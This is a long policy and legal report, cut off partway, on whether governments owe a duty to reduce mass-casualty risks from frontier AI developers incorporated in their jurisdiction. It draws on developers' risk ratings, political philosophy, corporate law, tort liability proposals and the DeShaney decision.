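# Whether states owe a duty to reduce public risks from AI developers incorporated in their jurisdiction

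## What a duty to protect the public is, and how companies are tied to states

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are both Delaware companies run from San Francisco. Both are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and people use their products across most of the world. Both have published documents that treat some of those models as able, without safeguards, to help a person with little training cause severe biological or chemical harm. Suppose somebody used such a model to kill several hundred people in another country. Delaware issued the company's charter, California houses its managers, and the United States governs both states, while the government of the country where the people died had no part in any of this. Whether any of these governments owed the victims an effort to reduce the risk beforehand is a question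 of both law and political morality, and courts have given quite different answers to it in related fields.

A state can be a nation, such as France, or a member of a federation, such as Delaware. Both can charter companies, so the question of duty applies to both, although under international law the United States is responsible for what Delaware does. This report concerns mass-casualty events, which kill or seriously injure dozens of people or more. Legislatures set different thresholds, and California's is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

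### Power, duty and liability

A power lets a government act but doesn't require it to. A city that has the power to lower the speed limit on a street can choose not to, and a resident who wants slower traffic can only lobby. A duty requires the government to act. If a statute requires the fire department to inspect every school once a year, a department that skips a school has broken the law even if there is no fire. Liability means having to pay for harm after it happens. If a driver breaks an axle in a pothole that the city had known about for months, the city has to pay for the repair.

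A government often has a power to protect the public without a duty to use it, or a duty without liability for damages if it fails. For example, a fire department can breach its duty to inspect a building and still owe nothing to people harmed in a fire there, because legislatures and courts commonly shield governments from claims for damages. More often, a government has only the power, with neither the duty nor the liability.

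American states can regulate AI under what US lawyers call the police power, a state's general authority to legislate for health, safety and welfare. Legislators use it often. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts over 1,200 AI bills introduced by state lawmakers in 2025, of which almost 150 became law, on matters from deepfakes to rogue AI systems. This activity is not evidence that any state had a duty to legislate, and enforcement is not evidence of a duty to enforce. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had aided mass shooters. In the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), the department describes itself as "authorized to enforce" the relevant law and says it has determined that the suit serves the public interest. This wording describes a power to sue rather than a duty, and nothing in the filing suggests that a Floridian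 could have compelled the department to sue if it had determined the opposite.

### Duties of effort and duties of result

Lawyers call a duty to take steps to protect people a positive obligation, as opposed to a duty not to harm them. Some positive obligations are duties of result, which a state meets only by achieving the required outcome. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention required its members to destroy their stockpiles by set dates. The United States missed its 2012 deadline and finished in 2023, and the years of expensive work in between did not satisfy its duty to finish on time. Other positive obligations are duties of effort, which international lawyers usually call due diligence. A state meets these duties by making reasonable efforts, even if the harm happens anyway, and breaches them by being careless.

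States could not meet a duty of result for AI, since no government can guarantee that nobody will ever misuse a model. Any plausible duty is therefore one of effort. The best-known judgment on what such a duty involves is from 2007, when the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, decided Bosnia's case against Serbia over the massacre at Srebrenica. The court did not find that Serbia had committed the genocide, but it found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent it, because Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and did not use it. The court held that the duty began when the state learned, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. It awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that an effort by Serbia would have averted the killing. The ruling does not carry over directly to AI, because genocide is a crime with its own treaty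 and an AI company is not a militia. But it would be at least as hard to prove that regulation would have prevented a particular attack.

Anyone who claims that a state owes such a duty has to say to whom the state owes it, what knowledge triggers it, and who can enforce it.

The victims of an AI-assisted attack would be hard to identify in advance, and many might be foreigners. This matters in the United States, where courts have often held that a government's duty to protect the public at large is not owed to any particular member of the public. A duty might arise only if officials had been warned of a specific threat, or it might be enough that they knew of a general danger, or that competent officials would have known. The duty might be enforced by an injured person in a domestic court, by another nation before an international tribunal, by a supervising agency, or only by voters. A duty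 that only voters can enforce is still real, but it is political rather than legal, so a victim cannot enforce it in court.

### Five links between a company and a state

It can be unclear which state would owe the duty, because a company can be linked to a state through its incorporation, its headquarters, the place where it develops its product, the market where it sells, or the place where the product does harm. All five are in the same town for a corner bakery, but they are rarely in the same state for a frontier AI developer.

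| Developer | State of incorporation | Headquarters | Where its researchers mostly work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware | San Francisco | California |
| Anthropic | Delaware | San Francisco | California |
| Google | Delaware | Mountain View, California | California and London |
| Meta | Delaware | Menlo Park, California | California |
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands (parent company) | Hangzhou, China | China |
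| Mistral AI | France | Paris | France |

Only Mistral comes close to having all its ties in one state, and even Mistral sells abroad. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is a difficult case for a duty based on incorporation alone. The duty would fall on the Cayman Islands, a territory with fewer than 100,000 people, while Alibaba's managers and engineers, and the officials who can enter its offices, are all in China. Development can also be spread across several places, since researchers may work in San Francisco while the computers run elsewhere. OpenAI uses a very large data centre in Abilene, Texas, and Amazon built one in Indiana for Anthropic's use.

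Each link between a company and a state supplies a different reason for holding the state responsible and a different means for it to act. The state of incorporation gave the company legal existence and shields its shareholders from its debts. But incorporation requires little connection to the state. Forming a Delaware corporation takes a short filing, a fee and an agent with an address in the state, and the founders need never go there. A state that hosts the company's headquarters or laboratory can question its staff and inspect its premises. A state where the company wants to sell its products can refuse it entry to the market until it meets the state's conditions. The state where harm would occur has the strongest interest in preventing it but often the weakest means of doing so, especially if it is a small country that the company ignores.

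Florida's suit relies on the last two links. All five OpenAI companies it names are Delaware entities with their principal place of business in San Francisco, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom Florida is also suing, lives in California. The Florida Attorney General bases the court's authority over them on ChatGPT's millions of users in Florida, the revenue from those users and the alleged injuries there. Every claim is brought under Florida law. If a court accepts this basis for its authority, incorporation elsewhere would not prevent the suit.

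Incorporation matters more in international law, but this lends little support to a duty to protect the public. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice said that a company's nationality traditionally depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office. The dispute was over which state could bring a claim on the company's behalf after Spain had allegedly mistreated it. A state's right to protect a company abroad does not by itself imply a duty to protect other people from that company.

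### What the state of incorporation controls, and what it does not

Under the internal affairs doctrine in the United States, the law of a company's state of incorporation governs relations among its directors, officers and shareholders, wherever the company does its work. The US Supreme Court explained in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) that without this doctrine, a company might face conflicting demands from different states. For example, one state might require a shareholder vote on a merger that another state let the board approve alone.

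Delaware law determines how OpenAI's and Anthropic's shareholders elect directors, when investors can sue the board, and what the board must consider. Both are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. In OpenAI's case, the main operating business took that form in a restructuring in October 2025. Delaware law also determines how much weight directors must give the public purpose, and California cannot change that by passing a statute about directors.

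California's corporations code applies some of the state's rules, including some on shareholder voting, to companies incorporated elsewhere that do most of their business in California and have mostly Californian shareholders. Companies on the major stock exchanges are exempt. The Delaware Supreme Court refused to follow this provision in *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), holding that Delaware law alone decided how a Delaware company's shareholders voted. California and Delaware, the two states that matter most to frontier developers, therefore disagree about when the law of the state of incorporation alone governs a company's internal affairs.

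It is much clearer that the doctrine covers only a company's insiders. The Supreme Court noted in a 1983 case about a Cuban state bank that different principles apply when the rights of outsiders are at stake. If a Delaware company poisons a river in Ohio, Ohio's environmental law applies and its regulators can act without Delaware's permission. Product safety, consumer protection, employment and criminal law work the same way. People harmed when an AI model helps somebody build a weapon are also outsiders.

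Delaware has nearly exclusive power over how a company incorporated there governs itself, but no special power over what the company's product does to strangers. This weakens the most natural reading of a duty based on incorporation. A Delaware safety statute would ordinarily apply to conduct and effects in Delaware, much as a Florida statute would in Florida. Anyone who argues that Delaware has a particular duty to the public has to show that rules about corporate boards and purposes can reduce the danger, or else rely on a connection that the other forty-nine states also have.

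### What governments can foresee

Most legal tests for positive obligations depend on what officials knew or should have known, because it would be unfair to hold a state responsible for a danger nobody could have foreseen. AI developers have themselves published much of the relevant information. With each major model, they release a safety document, usually called a system card, that rates the model against thresholds they set themselves.

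The two upper grades in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, are High and Critical. Under this policy, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. In a passage preserved by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in company documents, OpenAI defines a High model in biology as one that "could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm." OpenAI wrote there that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was being precautionary. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* puts the company's main reasoning model of 2025 in the same grade.

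OpenAI's ratings have since gone up. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* warned that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that this was its first model at the Critical level for cyber attack. This broadly means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates both new models Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry. Most cyber attacks do not kill anyone, and those that do kill indirectly, by stopping a hospital or a water supply, so a Critical cyber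 rating is not a forecast of deaths.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 between the two thresholds, but called this a much less clear judgment than for earlier models and wrote that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." In September it made the same judgment about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty." The November model comes in two versions, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations must apply to use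 Mythos, which is the same underlying model with looser safeguards.

Outside reviewers mostly debate the higher threshold rather than the lower one, including whether anyone would notice a model crossing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, but complained that the company had not made clear what result would count as crossing, and doubted that its method would give advance warning. Anthropic had updated that threshold three months earlier in its *Risk Report* (2026). *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* requests new tests designed with third parties, more trials with human participants, and independent risk assessments. For OpenAI's model, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found scores far above the median human expert on biology tests, but mixed changes from earlier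 models, with no distinct jump. SecureBio had about two and a half weeks between first access and its final report, which it delivered four days before release.

All these ratings depend on assumptions about safeguards, which have an uneven record. In September, Anthropic announced that it had blocked misuse of its models that could have supported biological weapons, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026). A month earlier, Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported the company's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had not been running on contractors' chats for eleven months. As a result, Anthropic downgraded an earlier verdict on its risks.

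After all this, a government could hardly claim that nobody had warned it of the general danger. But it may not have been warned of a specific attacker and target, which some legal tests require. The supply of warnings is also less secure than it looks. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that, with so little regulation in advance, frontier developers in the United States are governed largely by the common law of torts, the judge-made rules under which injured people can sue those who harmed them. A developer that expects lawsuits has a reason not to investigate a poorly understood risk or publish what it finds. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating such risks. If a state's duty extends to dangers it should have known about, as the Srebrenica judgment held for genocide,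 the duty might first require the state to set up such a body.

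## The political argument for a duty, and the arguments against it

Officials don't have a duty to act on a danger just because they can foresee it. Showing that they have one requires a theory of what governments are for, and several of the best-known theories are relevant to private companies that expose the public to risk.

### Obedience in exchange for protection

In 1651 Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, traced the authority of the state to people's wish to stay alive. His argument runs roughly like this:

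1. Without a government, people live in constant danger from one another.
2. To escape this, they agree to obey a sovereign, which can be a monarch or an assembly, and give up most of their freedom to protect themselves by force.
3. An obligation that people take on for a purpose lasts only while it can serve that purpose.
4. So subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them, and protecting them is the sovereign's job.

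In the chapter *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes wrote that subjects' obligation to the sovereign lasts "as long, and no longer" than the sovereign's power to protect them. In his account, subjects make their covenant with one another and the sovereign promises them nothing, so they can't hold the state to a bargain. In *Of the Office of the Sovereign Representative*, he did hold that the law of nature obliges the sovereign to secure "the safety of the people," but the sovereign answers for this to God alone. The limit on obedience also doesn't apply to a government that could regulate a dangerous company but chooses not to, because that government still has the power to protect its subjects.

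Hobbes's sovereign therefore has a duty that nobody on earth can enforce. Hobbes is more useful on what the duty requires. He says the sovereign should protect people mainly through general laws rather than by looking after individuals, and should give the rich and mighty no more hope of impunity than the poor. He considers a law good only if the people need it, and calls unnecessary laws "traps for money." He also holds that a grant of liberty is void if it leaves the sovereign unable to provide for the people's safety. On that view, no charter or promise of light regulation could oblige a state to stand by while a company endangered the public.

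About four decades later, in the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke treated the government as a trustee, someone who holds power for the benefit of others. He argued that people hand over power so that the government will preserve their lives, liberty and possessions, and that whoever accepts power on those terms must use it for those ends. It follows that a government that neglects a grave danger to its people's lives breaks its trust. In his view, people owe obedience to a legislature "acting pursuant to their trust," and can take the power back if the government abuses it.

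Locke's view of government as a trustee gives the public a claim that Hobbes denied them, but the people hold it collectively and enforce it through elections or, in the extreme, revolution. Trustees also have discretion, so one who studies a risky investment and accepts the risk has usually done nothing wrong, while one who never looks at the accounts has. Locke's argument is therefore stronger against a legislature that ignores AI risk than against one that considers it and decides to do little.

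The trust also doesn't extend to foreigners. Locke wrote that a state's laws "reach not a stranger," since foreigners never gave its legislature any authority. He was explaining why a state that punishes a foreigner must rely on the natural right to punish wrongdoing, which everyone has, rather than on its own statutes. He also believed that the law of nature forbids people to harm one another whether or not they share a government. A foreigner could therefore complain that Delaware had harmed her, but not that it had failed her as a trustee.

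### Rights that somebody has to guarantee

Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) starts from the person in danger rather than from the origins of government. Shue defines a moral right as the basis for a justified demand that society guarantee someone's actual enjoyment of something against standard threats. A right to physical security therefore requires protection even when nobody is attacking you. Shue calls physical security a basic right because people who lack it can't enjoy any other right. For example, a right to hold a meeting is of little use if anyone may beat up those who attend.

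Shue then argues that no single duty can provide such a guarantee. Everyone must avoid depriving others of their security, but some people won't, so somebody has to protect the potential victims. Protection sometimes fails, so somebody also has to aid those who have suffered. Human rights bodies have adopted versions of this scheme. In a case about oil pollution in the Niger Delta, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights held that Nigeria had violated the Ogoni people's rights, partly by failing to protect them from harm from Shell's operations.

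With AI, a government meets the duty not to deprive if it doesn't itself use a model to attack anyone. Rules on testing, security and access to dangerous models come under the duty to protect, and vaccines and hospital capacity come under the duty to aid. A state that concentrated on vaccines would still have done part of what Shue requires, so his argument isn't specifically one for regulating developers.

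The duty covers only standard threats, meaning foreseeable ones that society can do something about. One could object that a mass killing aided by an AI model is not a standard threat, since it may never have happened. But poisoning, epidemics and attacks on hospitals' computers are old threats, and the concern is that AI will make them easier to carry out.

Shue's rights belong to everyone, including foreigners, but this makes it hard to say who owes foreigners protection. *Shue on Basic Rights* (Woodward, 2002) argues that Shue's reasoning implies a duty to establish a world government, whose coercive power would undermine other rights that the same reasoning supports. If so, no arrangement could guarantee everything Shue wants. On a less ambitious reading, each state must at least protect people from the dangers it is well placed to control. That duty would fall more clearly on the United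 States and California than on Delaware.

### Nozick on risk and compensation

One of the most careful arguments for stopping dangerous private activity comes from a libertarian book, Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), although libertarians might seem certain to reject a state duty to reduce such risks. Nozick asked why people shouldn't be free to harm others if they pay full compensation afterwards. In his example, a man envies a neighbour who received $2,000 for a broken arm. If a stranger then told the man, "I may break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," the man would spend the month in fear.

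Nozick argued that some acts frighten people even when they expect full compensation, and that a system permitting such acts frightens many people who never become victims. Nobody compensates those people, since no particular attacker caused their fear. He concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in prohibiting such acts. He added that some injuries may be impossible to compensate and that someone who promises to pay may not have the money. All of these problems would arise if a developer offered to pay for any epidemic its model made possible.

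So far this is only a permission to prohibit, and Nozick held that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must compensate for the disadvantage they impose. For example, if they bar a man with epilepsy from driving, they owe him something towards taxis, but they owe nothing to somebody they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers. It is hard to say which case frontier AI resembles more. Driving is an ordinary part of life, while very few companies train frontier models, so a rule that applied to all of them would leave none worse off than the rest of the population. A state that banned one developer but not its rivals would find it harder to justify paying no compensation.

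Nozick does derive a duty from a permission in one case. His minimal state forbids people to enforce their own rights by methods it considers too risky, and it must compensate them by protecting them. Similarly, a San Franciscan who believed that an AI laboratory was about to release a dangerous model could not lawfully break in and cut the power. But this argument supports a duty only where people could otherwise have protected themselves, and hardly anyone could stop a biological attack by breaking into a laboratory's office.

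Philosophers have long attacked this part of the book. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, called Nozick's treatment of risky but non-aggressive acts "radically mistaken," and Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that his defence of the minimal state fails at every step. If Warren is right, Nozick has not justified the state's power to prohibit anything, in AI or elsewhere. The point about payment still holds, because a promise to pay more than one has is worthless whether or not Nozick's theory of the state is correct.

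### Whether a government can merely fail to act

A government accused of neglecting a danger can reply that it did nothing, and that doing nothing is less serious than doing harm. Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, deny that this reply is open to governments. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. A government always has some set of rules in place for how private people may treat one another.
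2. Leaving those rules alone is therefore a choice of one set over another.
3. Officials who choose rules that predictably lead to more deaths are answerable for that choice, even if they can't name the victims in advance.
4. So a government can't excuse preventable deaths by calling its choice an omission.

If a homeowner sues a factory over polluted air and loses, then on this view the court has given the factory a right to pollute, so it hasn't stayed out of the dispute. Sunstein and Vermeule also imagine an absolute monarch who writes all the law on homicide and then claims that she is as free as a private person not to get involved when her subjects kill each other.

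Their own application of the argument, to the death penalty, was far more controversial. They relied on a study estimating that each execution prevented about eighteen murders, and suggested that if such figures were right, governments might be obliged to keep the death penalty. In 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that research of this kind could not be used to judge whether executions deter murder, but the four steps don't depend on those figures.

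The most detailed reply is Adam Hosein's *Doing, Allowing, and the State*. Hosein concedes that governments are always acting but thinks the distinction that matters is between doing harm and allowing it. If a driver has swerved onto the pavement and doesn't turn the wheel to avoid a pedestrian, he kills the pedestrian even though he failed to act. Conversely, if a rescuer can reach five drowning people only by running over someone lying in the road, and she stops, the five die because of her choice, but she hasn't killed them. Hosein also argues that failing to prohibit something is different from authorising it, and that responsibility for a murder falls mainly on the person who chose to kill. A state becomes complicit through something more specific, as Sudan did by arming the militias that raided Darfur.

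*Killing in Good Conscience* adds that the reasoning would justify any injustice by the state that promised to prevent worse ones, not just executions. This is a serious problem for Sunstein and Vermeule on the death penalty, where the state itself would do the killing. It is much less of a problem for AI regulation, because making a company test its model before release doesn't require the state to kill anyone. Hosein accepts that states have duties to protect people, and special responsibilities to their own citizens. He ranks these duties below the duty not to inflict harm, but a lower-ranked duty can still easily outweigh the cost of some testing. Sunstein and Vermeule say that rejecting the distinction is only the beginning of the analysis, since even building a highway predictably kills some workers.

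The distinction between failing to help and doing harm matters for foreigners. If a state has special responsibilities to its own citizens, a foreigner has a weaker claim to its help than they do, but she still has a strong claim not to be harmed by it. Her case would therefore be much stronger if she could show that the state had contributed to the danger, for example by creating the company.

### What a charter adds

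Lawyers have long disagreed about whether a state creates a company or only registers it. On the grant theory, a corporation exists because the state chose to make one, and the state can attach conditions. Hobbes took this view of what he called bodies politic, which depend on the sovereign for their existence and limits. The classic American statement of the theory is Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), which called a corporation "an artificial being" that has only the properties its charter confers. But the same judgment held that the college's charter was a contract, which New Hampshire could not rewrite. States responded by reserving a power to amend the charters they issued, and Delaware has such a power today.

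On the contract theory, a corporation is a set of agreements among investors, managers, workers and lenders. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave an influential version in 1976. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel later built an account of corporate law on it, in which the state supplies a standard form so that the parties don't have to write out every term. If this theory is right, a state that charters a company is only helping private parties make an agreement, which doesn't make it responsible for the company's products.

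The contract theory works well for people who deal with the company. A bank that lends to a corporation knows it can't collect from the shareholders, so it can charge more interest or ask for a guarantee. But the theory doesn't work well for strangers. Somebody killed by a company's product never agreed to limited liability, which shields the shareholders from the company's debts. The investors couldn't have imposed it on him by a contract among themselves, so their protection against his claim comes from the law. Limited liability isn't inevitable, either. Until 1931, California made shareholders answer for a proportional share of their company's debts, and in 1991 the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed a similar rule for injuries to outsiders.

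The argument that a chartering state shares responsibility relies on this feature:

1. By granting limited liability, a state shields shareholders from losses beyond their investment.
2. If a company can cause more harm than its assets and insurance would cover, victims or taxpayers bear the rest.
3. The victims didn't agree to this, while the state arranged it and collects fees from the company.
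4. Anyone who knowingly helps to shift such a risk onto others, and profits from it, shares responsibility for reducing it.
5. So the chartering state shares responsibility for risks its companies could never pay for.

The second premise is true of only some disasters. American regulators commonly value the prevention of one death at about $13 million. At that rate, 10,000 deaths come to $130 billion. A developer valued at several hundred billion dollars might cover that on paper, although much of its value would vanish after the disaster. A million deaths come to $13 trillion, which no company has. Weil uses a disaster of that size in *Your AI Breaks It?* to explain the effect on incentives. Once the damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust its insurance, it has no further financial reason to care whether the harm gets larger.

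Limited liability accounts for only part of this gap. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, so without limited liability, victims could pursue one of the richest corporations in the world. This could matter a great deal for a disaster that cost $1 trillion, but it would matter less at $13 trillion, because even Microsoft could pay only a fraction of that. Most losses from the very largest disasters would go uncompensated even if the charter made shareholders liable.

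The fourth premise is too broad as it stands. Every American state offers limited liability to businesses of all kinds, not just AI developers. If offering it made states complicit in whatever companies did, states would share responsibility for nearly all commercial wrongdoing. Hosein's standard for complicity requires something like encouraging the wrong or deliberately supplying the means. Delaware's substantial revenue from incorporations does little to change this, since a landlord doesn't become responsible for a tenant's crimes by collecting rent.

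A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. If a state knows that a particular kind of company could cause far more harm than it could pay for, and still gives its shareholders the same limited liability as everyone else's, the state has decided who will bear the loss, much as the court did for the homeowner and the factory. It therefore has a duty to reconsider the terms of that limited liability. The state could require insurance or a minimum of capital, or make shareholders liable for mass-casualty harm. None of this would make Delaware responsible for inspecting models. Congress did link liability limits to safety oversight for nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability and federal regulators license the plants, but it did so through federal law rather than company charters.

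### Ten expected deaths a year

The same risk can look different to different governments. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the number killed, is 10 a year.

If the 10 expected deaths a year are spread across the United States in proportion to population, Delaware, with about 0.3% of the population, would have about 0.03 a year, or one every 33 years. The other 9.97 would be among people who can't vote in Delaware. California, with between 11% and 12% of the population, would have a little over one a year. If the deaths are instead spread across the whole world in proportion to population, the United States would have about 0.4 a year and Delaware roughly 0.001.

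Suppose a safety rule would halve the risk. If each death avoided is valued at $13 million, the rule would be worth $65 million a year to the country. Delaware legislators who counted only their own residents would value it at about $195,000 a year, and would reject it if it cost the state $1 million a year in lost incorporations. Even caring, well-informed legislators could do this, because the costs would fall on Delaware and almost all the benefits elsewhere.

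The incentive is even weaker because the event has only about a 0.4% chance of happening during a governor's four-year term. A governor who ignored the risk would almost certainly leave office without anyone noticing that they had done so.

What the legislators ought to do depends on where the duty comes from. If it comes only from the bargain or trust between a government and its own people, Delaware owes effort in proportion to 0.03 deaths, which is almost none. If it comes from a human right to security, all 10 deaths count, but every other government that could help also has a duty. If it comes from Delaware's part in shifting the risk, all 10 deaths count against Delaware in particular, since a person is not entitled to endanger strangers just because they live across a border. Hosein similarly argues that a state's special responsibilities to its citizens don't increase the harm it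 may inflict on non-citizens. The charter argument is therefore worth most to people outside Delaware, but it also has the most doubtful premise.

### Objections and replies

Some critics would reject the duty because it interferes with the liberty to innovate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Nozick still held near the end of his career that a society may use coercion only to enforce negative rights, which are rights not to be interfered with. Narveson likewise argues that the basic duties people may enforce on one another are duties not to inflict evils. But a rule against exposing strangers to a serious risk of death enforces that kind of duty. The objection is stronger against measures that go beyond preventing harm, such as taxing the public to pay for safety research, and against rules that restrict harmless models along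 with dangerous ones.

A related worry is that duties to help have no natural limit. Lichtenberg, in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, describes the fear that if we accept such duties, they will take over our lives. Sunstein and Vermeule have a good answer in the case of officials, which is that asking them to do their jobs does not threaten their personal liberty. But governments have limited money and staff, so the duty can only be to give AI risk a reasonable share of attention alongside risks such as floods and road accidents.

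The objection from lost benefits is harder to answer, because it uses Sunstein and Vermeule's own reasoning. If a government is answerable for deaths it could have prevented by regulating, it is also answerable for deaths its regulations cause. In the example, a rule that halved the risk would save five expected lives a year, but it would be a bad rule if it also delayed a medicine that would have saved twenty. Weil replies that developers should pay for the harm they cause. If a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers will be willing to bear the cost and carry on, slowing down only when expected damages begin to rival the benefits. This assumes that the developer can charge for most of the good it does. A company whose model helped to find a cheap vaccine might capture very little of the value, so full liability could discourage it too much. The duty must therefore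 be to weigh both sides, so a state could sometimes meet it by deciding against a restriction.

Nobody knows the odds, and the conclusion can change with them. In the example, odds of 1 in 100,000 a year mean 0.1 expected deaths a year, and odds of 1 in 50 mean 200. Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm, but the principle alone doesn't determine how much a legislature should spend. Ignorance of the odds is a better objection to costly restrictions than to inexpensive inquiries. A state that can't tell whether to expect 0.1 deaths a year or 200 has a strong reason to find out, for example through the independent checks that Ramakrishnan proposes.

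Companies, and the criminals who misuse their products, bear the primary responsibility for any harm, but the state can be responsible too. If a lifeguard ignores a drowning child whom somebody else pushed in, we blame both. A state can also respect the company's primary responsibility by making sure the company carries it. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its activity causes however careful it was. American law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite. He argues that it would keep AI companies from passing their costs to society, and that US state legislatures could adopt it because tort law is mostly state law.

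Strict liability isn't enough on its own, because it only works if the defendant can still pay and the courts still function. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. He calculates that if there are 1,000 such near misses for every catastrophe, the damages can deter harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there are only ten, they probably can't deter the worst harms, and Weil accepts that the government might then have to approve models before release. The case for a duty on the state is strongest in that situation, since nobody else can make the company take the risk seriously.

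The last objection is that a state would achieve nothing by acting, because companies can move. This is a real difficulty for a duty based on incorporation, because a company can change its state of incorporation by a vote and some paperwork, without moving any employees, as Tesla did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024. Moving a laboratory and its researchers is much harder, and giving up a large market is harder still. Weil acknowledges that strong liability rules might drive developers to places with laxer rules. They would still be liable to people they injured in stricter countries, but victims might be unable to collect if the developer had no substantial assets there. He therefore suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

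Futility would excuse a state only if its effort made no difference, and the possibility that companies would leave doesn't prove that. Some companies will stay because they value Delaware's courts or don't want investors to see them avoiding a safety rule. The excuse also leaves the public unprotected when every state uses it, even if it is reasonable for each state on its own. Delaware would do nothing because Nevada would take its companies, and Nevada would do nothing because Texas would. A state in this position can still support an agreement with other states or a federal rule, which companies couldn't escape by reincorporating in another state.

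## DeShaney and Castle Rock: why the US Constitution gives no general right to protection

Americans who think their government should have protected them from a dangerous company might look first to the Constitution. Under the Fourteenth Amendment, no state may "deprive any person of life, liberty, or property, without due process of law," and an 1871 statute, usually called Section 1983, lets people sue state and local officials who violate it. But a city that ignores a danger hasn't obviously deprived anyone of life, liberty, or property. The Supreme Court has twice considered whether this kind of neglect can violate the Constitution, and it ruled for the government both times, although officials had received repeated warnings about a particular attacker and particular victims.

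### Joshua DeShaney

The U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989) concerned Joshua DeShaney, a Wisconsin boy whose father beat him. In January 1982 the father's second wife told the police about the abuse. The father denied it to county social workers, who took no further action. A year later a hospital found bruises all over Joshua, and a court placed him in the hospital's temporary custody. Three days later, a team of county officials and doctors decided they had too little evidence to keep him, and he went home. A caseworker then visited the house nearly 20 times and recorded suspicious injuries, while emergency room staff twice reported new ones. In March 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him into a coma and left him with severe brain damage.

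The Court held, six to three, that the county had not violated Joshua's rights. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the clause limits what a state may do to people and doesn't guarantee them a minimum level of safety. He said its purpose was "to protect the people from the State," and its framers left the question of how far the state should protect people from each other to ordinary politics. He added that if social workers took a child away too early, the father might sue them under the same clause.

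Joshua's lawyers also argued that the county had taken on a duty because it knew of the danger and had promised to help. Rehnquist answered that neither knowledge nor a promise creates a constitutional duty. By that reasoning, the warnings that AI developers publish about their models wouldn't create one either, however explicit. But he said that Wisconsin could make its officials liable under its own tort law, and that a state that withheld protection from a disfavoured minority would violate the Equal Protection Clause, a different part of the Fourteenth Amendment.

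Justice William Brennan argued in dissent that Wisconsin had not merely stood by, because it had set up a system that sent every report of child abuse to one county department. Neighbours, doctors and police officers reasonably felt that they had done their part once they reported what they saw, so if the department did nothing, nobody else would step in. Brennan thought that children like Joshua might be worse off with such a system than without one. His argument resembles Nozick's claim that a state that stops people from protecting themselves must protect them instead. It would also apply fairly well to an AI agency that told companies to report dangerous users to it alone and then ignored the reports. Brennan would not have held officials liable for honest mistakes of judgment, but he wanted to give Joshua's lawyers a chance to show that the inaction had been arbitrary. In a separate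 dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun compared the majority to the judges who had refused to help fugitive slaves, claiming that the law left them no choice.

### Jessica Gonzales

After *DeShaney*, lawyers looked for cases in which a state had gone beyond a general promise and ordered its officials to act. One was the U.S. Supreme Court case *Town of Castle Rock, Colorado v. Gonzales* (2005). Jessica Gonzales had a restraining order against her estranged husband. Colorado law provided that a police officer with good reason to believe someone had violated such an order "shall arrest" that person or, if an arrest was impractical, seek a warrant.

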